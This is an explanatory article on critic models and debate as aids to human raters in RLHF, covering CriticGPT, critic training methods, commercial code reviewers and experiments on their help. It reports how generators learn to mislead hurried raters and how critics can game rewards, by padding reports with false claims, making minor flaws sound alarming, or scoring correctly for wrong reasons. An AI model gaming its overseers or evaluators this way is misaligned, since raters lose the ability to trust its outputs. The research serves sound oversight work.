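# Critic models and debate as aids to human evaluation of AI outputs, and how generators learn to game the critic

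## What does a critic do for a person who rates AI outputs?

A critic model, or critic, is an AI system that reads a task and another system's output and tells a rater what is wrong with the output. The rater is a person who scores or compares outputs, and the generator is the system that produced them. Each separate claim the critic makes, such as "this line lets users open files they should not see", is called a criticism. Developers want critics because language models now write programs, research summaries and long arguments that a rater often cannot check alone in the time available. The rater's scores are also used to train the generator, so they affect what it writes next.

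### How ratings train a generator

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people compare outputs. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any new output. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that its outputs score highly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built this loop for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the feedback the rest of the time. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,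 Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to the language model GPT-3, after the model had learned to imitate answers written by contractors. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

The weak point is visible in the reward model's arithmetic. Write $r(x)$ for the number that the reward model gives to output $x$. Carried over from video clips to whole outputs, the rule that Christiano and colleagues fitted is

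$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}}$$

and training picks the $r$ that best predicts the choices people made. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose $x_2$ has a security hole that $x_1$ lacks, and no rater notices. If the two are otherwise equally good, raters split evenly, both outputs get the same reward, and nothing in training discourages the hole. Now suppose that the careless version is also shorter and tidier, and wins 60% of comparisons. Its reward comes out higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and training pushes the generator towards the hole.

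Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this pattern with real raters. They measured separately whether an output was correct, whether a person approved it, and how the reward model scored it. On questions about long passages, RLHF against a reward model fitted to human evaluations raised approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before. They had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), so these figures apply to people in a hurry, who, as Wen and colleagues point out, usually supply the ratings.

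Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts how its definition has shifted. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described a shortage of human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising a system that might outperform its supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. A critic could help with the first problem by saving the rater a search and with the second by supplying knowledge the rater lacks, but the second kind of help is much harder to verify.

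### Checking a stated flaw against finding one

The case for critics depends on the premise that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of code, where verifying one bug takes less work than searching for bugs.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic for code. In one example, the task asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer used startswith() to test whether the file's absolute path began with the name of the safe directory. That test looks right and reads almost like the request. CriticGPT commented that it is insecure, because a user could get round it with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location)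 or a similarly named directory, and recommended os.path.commonpath() instead.

A rater working alone would probably notice this flaw only if they had seen it before. If a critic points it out, the rater can confirm it with one example. The path /safedir_private/keys.txt begins with /safedir, so it passes the test, and the function opens a file it should have refused. CriticGPT also attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer, so the rater knows where to look.

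The function commonpath() also works on the text of the paths and does not follow links, so the proposed fix handles similar directory names but does not, on its own, solve the problem with symbolic links. A rater who correctly accepts the criticism can therefore still be wrong to accept the fix.

A critic makes a rater's job easier only when it has already found the flaws, which is slow work for people and difficult for models. The contractors McAleese and colleagues employed had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they took around fifty minutes per example to write their own criticisms. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which models compare two research proposals that differ by a single planted flaw, and frontier models miss many of the pairs. Real proposals have several weaknesses at once and come with no corrected version for comparison, so the test probably overstates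 how well models find flaws in practice.

The premise that criticisms are easy to check has less direct support. In the summarisation study of Saunders and colleagues, people who ranked criticisms by helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than people who ranked the summaries themselves. This doesn't refute the premise, because ranking criticisms by helpfulness is a vaguer task than deciding whether one of them is true, and the summaries were not very hard to judge. But it does suggest that checking is easier than usual in the file-path example, where one test settles the matter.

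### The analogy with complexity theory

Computer scientists have a precise version of the premise that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find such a trip, but anyone can quickly verify one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

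Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, mapped ways of training AI onto these classes by putting a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ in the place of the human. If the model imitates answers that $H$ produces, it stays within P. If $H$ only judges an output $x$ that the model proposes for a task $q$, as in RLHF, the model can reach NP, the problems of the form $\exists x.\, H(q,x)$ ("there is an output that $H$ approves"). Criticism adds a quantifier:

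$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

Here $y$ is a criticism, and $H$ returns 1 when $y$ fails to show that $x$ is wrong. The formula is true if there is an output that no criticism shows to be wrong. Such problems form a class called $\Sigma_2 P$, which contains NP and which most computer scientists believe is larger. Saunders and colleagues conclude from this that plain RLHF rewards outputs in which people find no flaws, while critic-assisted RLHF rewards outputs in which people find none with a critic's help.

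Irving and colleagues say that these arguments are "analogies only". The analogy is weakest at the symbol $\forall$, which covers every possible criticism, because a real critic offers only a few. Saunders and colleagues, for example, sampled eight per summary. One successful criticism shows that an output is flawed, but a critic's failure to find a flaw shows very little unless the critic would have found any flaw that was there.

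The human is also a worse judge than $H$. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading criticism of a good output may look just like a good criticism of a poor one. Some flaws are hard to point to. McAleese and colleagues note that a complex bug can spread over many lines of a program, but they did not study such cases.

For some tasks, judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, where the bare answer gives the rater nothing to inspect, though they think that asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier than answering. Saunders and colleagues list among their limitations that "Evaluation is not always easier than generation", and their example is a plan to solve climate change. A critic might object that the plan would do great economic damage. To check that objection, the rater has to settle complex economic questions,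 which may depend on forecasts of what climate change will do, so the objection doesn't reduce the problem to something the rater can verify.

### Critics and other aids to judgment

Several other devices also help someone judge an output. The table shows what each might offer on the file-path function.

| Aid | What it provides | On the file-path function, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A single number | 0.7 |
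| Fixed rubric | A mark on each criterion that someone wrote in advance | "Restricts access to the directory: yes" |
| Consultant | The case for one answer, which may be right or wrong, with no opponent | An argument that the function is safe |
| Debater | Arguments for one side, with an opponent who replies | "It is safe", then the reply "It opens /safedir_private/keys.txt" |
| Critic | A list of flaws, each tied to a part of the output | "startswith() is insecure here, because..." |

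A reward model gives the rater a score but no reasons to check. A rubric does give reasons, but only those its writer foresaw, and whoever applies it still has to notice that the directory test fails. A consultant is perhaps the easiest to confuse with a critic, since both are single models that address a person, but a consultant defends an assigned answer while a critic looks for faults. A consultant assigned the wrong answer therefore has an incentive not to mention the flaw. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers consultancy alongside debate for this reason, in the hope that an expert who may be unreliable is safer to listen to when another expert can answer back. These methods can also be combined. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic using a reward model that scored its criticisms.

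### From debate to trained critics

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by starting with tasks that people can demonstrate, then moving to tasks that people cannot perform but can judge. Some outputs have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and for these they imagine a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers. A reported flaw may itself be mistaken, so another model should be able to criticise the criticism, and so on until a person can decide. Language models in 2018 were too weak to try this in words, so their paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits.

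Later that year Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains the rater's assistants in stages. An agent, $A_1$, learns from unaided human feedback on a task that people can evaluate. People then use $A_1$ to help evaluate another agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, and in general $A_{k-1}$ helps train $A_k$. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant to do it with ordinary RLHF.

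In the same paper, Leike and colleagues warn that if none of the assistants covers some aspect of the work, the new agent may optimise that aspect "in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". They suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another, acting as a critic of the evaluation itself, point out what the division omits. They also warn that the mistakes of $A_{k-1}$ could grow into larger mistakes in $A_k$, but leave open whether they would do so or die out along the way.

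Saunders and colleagues put the idea into practice in 2022 by training large language models on human-written criticisms of summaries. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the work as a step in the programme that began with debate and recursive reward modelling. It cites as a forerunner an experiment in which chapter summaries helped people judge the summary of a whole book. CriticGPT, which followed in 2024, was trained with RLHF and applied to real programming tasks.

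Neither study trained a generator on the assisted ratings and checked whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but too expensive. They assumed instead that ratings that catch more bugs will produce a better generator, though they noted that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own and that consistent errors in ratings may degrade training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Some research has meanwhile moved closer to that test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate mainly as a source of reward labels, whereas earlier experiments had mostly tested whether it helps a person find the answer.

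### Notation

A few symbols make the arrangement exact. An output $x$ has a set of real flaws, $F(x)$. The critic reports a set of criticisms, $C(x)$. If we treat a true criticism and the flaw it describes as the same item, the true criticisms are $C(x) \cap F(x)$, and the remainder of $C(x)$ is spurious. Two ratios then describe the report:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|C(x) \cap F(x)|}{|F(x)|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|C(x) \cap F(x)|}{|C(x)|}$$

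The rater checks the report, accepts some of the flaws it lists, $A(x)$, and adds any flaws noticed without help, $U(x)$. The rater then gives a score $s(x)$, which is lower when $A(x) \cup U(x)$ contains more flaws or worse ones.

If a program has four real flaws and the critic makes three criticisms, two of them true, the critic's recall is 1/2 and its precision is 2/3. Suppose the rater accepts the two true criticisms, rejects the false one and finds a third flaw without the critic's help. The fourth flaw lies outside $A(x) \cup U(x)$, so the score would be the same without it, and a generator trained on such scores gets no reward for removing it. If the rater had also accepted the false criticism, the score would have dropped for a flaw that does not exist.

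On realistic tasks, nobody knows the full set of flaws $F(x)$, so researchers use a reference list $L(x)$ of the flaws that annotators recorded for the output. A critic that reports a real flaw missing from $L(x)$ gets no credit for it and may even lose marks, as if it had invented the flaw.

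## How is a critic trained?

A developer can train a critic to imitate criticisms written by people, as Saunders and colleagues did, or let the model write its own criticisms and reward the good ones, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT. Imitation is simpler, but it keeps the critic close to what its human teachers would have noticed. Rewards can take a critic beyond that if the person or system giving them can tell a good criticism from a bad one. Much of the work since 2024 has addressed that problem.

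### Imitating written criticisms

Saunders and colleagues started from more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. A typical question asks for a summary of a story's setting. Most of the training tasks need a model's output to work on, so the researchers collected their data in rounds:

1. People wrote summaries, and a model learned to write them too.
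2. People took that model's summaries, marked whether each had a flaw, described the flaw and wrote an improved version.
3. People read criticisms written by a newer model and judged whether each was valid and helpful.

In one example, a story about a quiet king ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", but the summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the improved summary names the game.

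After each round the researchers trained a new model on all the tasks together. The final model could write a summary, judge whether a summary was flawed, criticise it, assess the criticism and revise the summary. They combined the tasks so that the critic could use whatever the summariser had learned, including any ability to recognise mistakes.

The model always writes a criticism when asked for one, even if the summary is perfect, so its other skills are needed to filter the results. To rank criticisms, the researchers asked the model whether each was helpful and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

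$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{\Pr(\text{Yes})}{\Pr(\text{Yes}) + \Pr(\text{No})}$$

They could then sample several criticisms and keep the one with the highest score.

All of this was supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict what a person wrote. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way is unlikely to produce a criticism that none of their contractors would have written. People found their model's criticisms helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model, but much less often than those written by people.

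### Planting bugs and ranking reports

To train CriticGPT, contractors first insert a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote and describe the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They then run an existing critic on the program three times and check that it misses the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so contractors checked many of the bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

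The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. If the critic catches a bug with probability $p$ on each attempt, the bug qualifies with probability $1 - p^3$. A bug that the critic catches half the time qualifies 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches nine times in ten qualifies 27% of the time. The rule therefore keeps many bugs that the critic catches on some attempts and misses on others. These bugs are useful for the next step, which compares several reports on the same program.

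The contractor who planted the bug sees four reports, each containing everything one critic wrote about the output. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rates each report from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear, severe problem, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it is and how good it is overall. The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF, in which a reward model learns the overall rankings and the critic is trained against that model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

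Planting a bug makes the contractors' job easier because they already know one thing that a good report should mention. With an ordinary program, they have to work out whether each criticism is true and whether the report missed anything, and many programs have no serious bug to find. Contractors agreed with one another far more about whether a report included the planted bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which reports they preferred when they had a known bug to refer to.

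When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4 judged the results, and the team did not repeat the test with human judges. They suspect that disagreements among raters produced a worse reward model. Under the preference formula from the previous section, a report that wins 90% of comparisons gets a reward ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than its rival's. If noisy ratings cut its wins to 55%, the gap shrinks to 0.2, and the critic has much less to learn from. Another possible cause is that many unmodified programs had no serious bugs, so comparing reports on them taught the critic little about finding such bugs.

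The full method worked well on planted bugs. The team roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few of them as CriticGPT did. But the critic learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Trading recall against precision

A report that makes more claims is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include something trivial or false. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious. Its reports became much more precise, but on naturally occurring bugs they could be less comprehensive than those of ChatGPT, which had received more training.

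The team's method for adjusting this balance without retraining the critic is called Force Sampling Beam Search. It builds each report one highlighted passage and comment at a time:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four reports that begin this way.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Strip the end marker from each of the two, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. Open a new highlight and sample four continuations of each.
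4. Score and select again, and carry on until there have been four rounds of sampling.

The first round yields four candidates and each of the other three yields eight (two reports with four continuations each), which makes 28. In general, with $n$ continuations, $k$ reports kept and $d$ rounds, the number is $n[k(d-1)+1]$. The search then looks back over all 28 candidates, including the short ones from early rounds, and picks the report $c$ with the highest value of

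$$\text{RM}(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where RM is the reward model's score, $h$ counts the highlights and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each one. Suppose that three of the candidates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Candidate | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.6 | **1.8** | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.4** | 3.6 |
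| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.9** |

The search selects the short report when the bonus is small and the long report, despite its poor score, when the bonus is large. It accepts another highlight as long as that highlight lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus, $\lambda$. Contractors were told to mark reports down for nitpicks and false claims, so a doubtful comment tends to lower the score. Raising $\lambda$ therefore lets in more doubtful comments, along with some real bugs that the search would otherwise leave out.

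McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which gave CriticGPT's reports an average of two, three, four and five highlights. They used the four-highlight setting for most of their results, but did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training a generator. They also ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model. Its reports became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, presumably because a search can only choose from what the model proposes.

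### What the critic gets paid for

Reinforcement learning can teach a critic to criticise badly if the reward is poorly designed. The simplest case is a reward for catching one known bug, with no penalty for anything else. Suppose each criticism is an independent guess with a 20% chance of naming the bug. The critic then gets the reward 20% of the time with one guess, 67% with five and 89% with ten, even if its other criticisms are false. A reward for length has a similar effect, because it encourages additional claims before anyone has checked them. The bonus in the beam search is therefore safe only alongside a reward model that penalises false claims.

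If the critic is rewarded only for finding the planted bug, it gets no reward for reporting flaws that occur naturally in the program. McAleese and colleagues reduced this limitation by asking raters about other severe problems and by training on the overall ranking.

Overall rankings have a different weakness, since they reward a report for convincing a rater. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors might struggle to check obscure claims and that style would influence their preferences. If so, a critic could earn a higher ranking by making a minor problem sound alarming. The team didn't train a critic on persuasion alone, so the evidence for this is indirect, but their published samples show what it might look like. In the file-path example from the previous section, CriticGPT caught the flawed directory test but added that opening the file in read mode could "create unintended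 vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the task never asked for write access. The researchers note that the report overstates its other issues. A rater in a hurry might well mistake such a comment for thoroughness.

### Rewarding criticism that leads to a correct revision

A critic's reward can depend on whether its criticism helps, instead of on people's impressions of it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues gave a critic a programming problem and a generator's attempt at it. The generator revised its program after reading the critic's report, and the critic received a reward of 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 if it didn't. The generator stayed fixed during training.

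Few reports lead to a successful revision, so the critic first needed examples to imitate. Xie and colleagues ran each program and gave the results to a model, which used them to write a report. They then trained the critic to produce the same report without seeing the results. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they sampled a group of reports on each program and compared each report's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

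$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If only one report in a group of four leads to a passing program, it gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so training makes reports like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the results were as follows.

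| Feedback to the generator | Programs that pass | Wrong programs put right | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

After imitation training, the critic prompted more changes, but good and bad changes increased by nearly the same amount. Reinforcement learning produced the gain, much of which came from leaving correct programs unchanged. Three rounds of criticism and revision raised the pass rate to 15.15%.

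How readily a critic recommends changing an answer depends on the details of its reward, as Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Critique-RL* with primary-school maths problems. When they rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct, it became too conservative and tended to advise the generator to keep its answer. This was probably an easy way to earn reward, since a generator of this size solved about two-thirds of such problems unaided. They then gave the critic a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, but only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic became too aggressive, and some correct answers became wrong.

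Their remedy trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. The second also rewards successful revisions, and it uses a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model to preserve the critic's judgement. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the smaller of their two main models judged answers correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a critic trained with the method of Xie and colleagues. The accuracy of the revised answers differed less, at 48.6% compared with 46.1%. Without the second-stage safeguards, the new critic's two figures fell to 77.7% and 47.3%.

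*RefCritic* (2025) also rewards critics in mathematics both for correct verdicts and for feedback that leads to effective revisions. *ProCrit* (2026) applies the idea to detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images. It neither rewards nor penalizes feedback that brings no visible improvement, so that critics gain nothing from generic advice.

These methods suit a critic that advises a model better than one that advises a rater. A successful revision shows that the critic's report helped the generator, but the report may not have described the real flaw. A critic could earn the reward by working out the solution itself and passing it on. Xie and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their example reports to suggest starting from scratch when a program failed completely. A generator can act on that advice, but it doesn't identify the flaw for a rater. The reward also doesn't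 account for bugs that the tests miss. For example, the file-path function from the previous section would pass any test suite that never tries a directory with a similar name.

### Critics inside reward models

Xie and colleagues' critics also end each report with a verdict, so they can serve as generative reward models, which write an analysis before scoring an output. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for mathematical proofs built around such a model. Its critic, called a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and then gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. That score becomes the reward for a generator that writes proofs.

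Shao and colleagues first trained their verifier to match the scores of mathematical experts. If the experts gave a proof $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, or 0 if its report was in the wrong format. The problems it listed in the report didn't affect the reward. Suppose that a proof omits a small case and the experts give it 0.5. A verifier that misses the omission and objects to a correct inequality still gets the full reward of 1 if it also gives the proof 0.5. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability.

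They closed it with a validator, a second model that checks whether the problems in a report exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of reports to train this model, and the verifier's new reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the validator's grade for the report. Because the terms multiply, a correct score no longer earns anything if the validator gives the reasons behind it a zero.

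The validator's average grade for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. This is weak evidence that the reports became more truthful, because the validator had also supplied part of the training reward. A verifier that had learned to exploit the validator's mistakes would show the same improvement. Human experts marked the final system's competition proofs and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But those proofs came from a search over many candidates, with up to 64 verification reports on each, so the result doesn't isolate what the validator contributed.

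### Code reviewers in production

Critics for code are now commercial products. They comment on pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit to a shared codebase. Developers are free to ignore them, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that this is why OpenAI's reviewer favours precision. In their experience, people bypass a checking system that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They propose that a reviewer should make a comment only if its expected value is positive. If $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost saved by catching the bug, $V$ the cost of checking the comment and $F$ the damage done by a false alarm, the condition is

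$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and the trust lost from a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10. A bug that would waste five hours is then worth mentioning if the reviewer is just 5% sure of it. One that would waste 20 minutes is worth mentioning only if the reviewer is more than 50% sure, and a typo that would waste 2 minutes isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain.

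When a critic's verdicts train a generator and no person has to read them, Trębacz and colleagues say that catching as many mistakes as possible matters more and that some oversensitivity is acceptable. Training-time checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. The researchers therefore train the reviewer as a separate task and warn against using one model for both purposes. A generator trained to pass an oversensitive checker may, for example, write overly cautious code. A critic that assists raters falls between these cases, because a person has to check its claims but a missed flaw can still be rewarded.

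Better tools can ease the trade-off. When Trębacz and colleagues let a reviewer model explore the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. By October 2025, the system was reviewing over 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and authors within OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and a code change doesn't prove that the comment was right.

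Developers have been less receptive to another product, CodeRabbit. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its reviews in public projects and found that developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. The main reasons for rejection included false positives and comments that were redundant or outside the scope of the change. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports similar complaints from engineers about several deployed reviewers. They said that noisy comments slow them down and put them off using the tools.

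AI code reviewers differ widely in how they trade precision against recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduces a reviewer of the same name, which reached a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the underlying model. With two of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Code found more problems (a recall of 23–29%), but only 7–8% of its comments matched a known problem. OpenAI's Codex had a precision of 28% and a recall of only 5%. OpenCodeReview's own developers ran this comparison. It counts a comment as wrong if it matches nothing on the reference list, so the precision figures may be too low for every tool.

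Recall looks much higher in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), where Yang, He and colleagues tested reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored 47.7% five months earlier. Scores fell sharply on one company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Counting only the top five comments stops a reviewer from winning by writing more, but the measure doesn't account for whether the other four are true, so a top-ranked reviewer could still make enough false comments that developers switch it off.

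## Do critics help people find flaws they would miss?

People who see a critic's report find more flaws than people who work alone, and many of the extra flaws are real. The two main experiments behind this finding, from OpenAI in 2022 and 2024, tested critics far weaker than today's. There is much less evidence that critics help people judge an output correctly. Studies published since 2025 show that AI assistance can make people less accurate when the assistant is wrong.

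### Criticising summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Each question about a passage had three summaries. The model that served as the critic wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. The misleading one had a flaw meant to be hard to detect. For each summary, one contractor worked alone and another had the critic's help, which made six conditions with a different contractor in each.

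Contractors with help saw up to eight distinct criticisms, ranked by the model's helpfulness scores. They could adopt a criticism with one click and then edit it.

| Measure | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which contractors found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
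| Valid share of criticisms of misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The misleading summaries provide the best evidence, because their writers knew what the flaw was and could check whether each contractor had found it. Both detection rates have a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error. A real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Even with help, contractors missed the intended flaw more often than they found it.

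The writers also judged whether the contractors' other criticisms were valid. With the critic's help, contractors made more criticisms, but the share that were valid barely changed, so they also made more false ones. The figures in the table imply that false criticisms rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. No one checked criticisms of the model-written summaries this way, so part of the drop in their average rating may come from false or trivial complaints. Minor flaws accounted for the largest increase, though contractors also found more flaws they considered major or critical.

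The critic's help added almost no time. In an earlier version of the experiment, contractors found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four criticisms and 1.31 with eight, and they took about six minutes in each case. But summaries are fairly easy to judge, so the result may not apply to harder tasks. The critic had also learned from criticisms by the same pool of contractors, so some of its benefit may have come from reminding people of flaws they would have caught had they been more careful.

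### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried a harder task. Contractors reviewed programs written by ChatGPT, working either alone or from a CriticGPT report pre-filled in the answer box. They could keep, delete or reword CriticGPT's comments and add their own. Other contractors then compared the finished reports without knowing who or what had written them.

On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reports to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred reports by people working with CriticGPT to reports by people working alone in 60.4%. The margins of error overlap, so these figures give no sign that human editing made the critic's reports more popular.

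Contractors who used the critic wrote more comprehensive reports than contractors working alone. Their reports were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false claims.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, states that people with the critic outperform those without it 60% of the time. The 60% figure is the preference rate above, not a measure of accuracy.

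The naturally occurring errors in the test programs also limit the comparison, because an earlier rater had already caught them, so they exclude the flaws that people usually miss. The planted bugs were harder to spot, and CriticGPT caught far more of them than unaided contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to the difficulty of the bugs and the contractors' unfamiliarity with particular software libraries.

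### Answers that a first rater called flawless

In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues looked more directly for flaws that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said that the criticism identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

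The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic tends to flag worse answers, the first figure would be higher even if nobody read the criticisms. The comparison therefore doesn't show that criticisms make a second rater four times as likely to find a serious flaw.

Suppose the critic flags a fraction $f$ of the answers, and these include every answer that an unaided second rater would mark down. That rater would mark down $6\%/f$ of the flagged answers. If the critic flags half of all answers, this rate is 12%, and the criticisms could account for the rise from 12% to 24%. If it flags a quarter, the rate is 24% without the criticisms, so they would have added nothing.

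The reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, so they may have marked some answers down for problems that did not exist. A cleaner experiment would use only flagged answers, show the criticism to a random half of the reviewers, and have experts check the reviewers' verdicts.

Even a critic that only picks out suspicious answers would be useful to a developer who can't check every rating twice. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a problem, and saw fewer invented ones, when they started with the criticisms the reward model scored highest.

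### Choosing the better output

In RLHF, raters usually choose the better of two outputs, and listing more flaws doesn't guarantee a better choice. A critic might find one trivial flaw in each output, or describe a small flaw in the better one so vividly that the rater picks the other. Both OpenAI teams tested critics on this kind of choice, and the results were disappointing.

Saunders and colleagues took the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer and tested whether reading criticisms brought a single person closer to it. Human-written criticisms helped significantly. Model-written ones produced only small improvements that could have been noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The results suggest that criticisms can help people evaluate outputs, but that the 2022 critic models were not good enough.

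McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard of correctness. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a criticism of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critic did not help them significantly.

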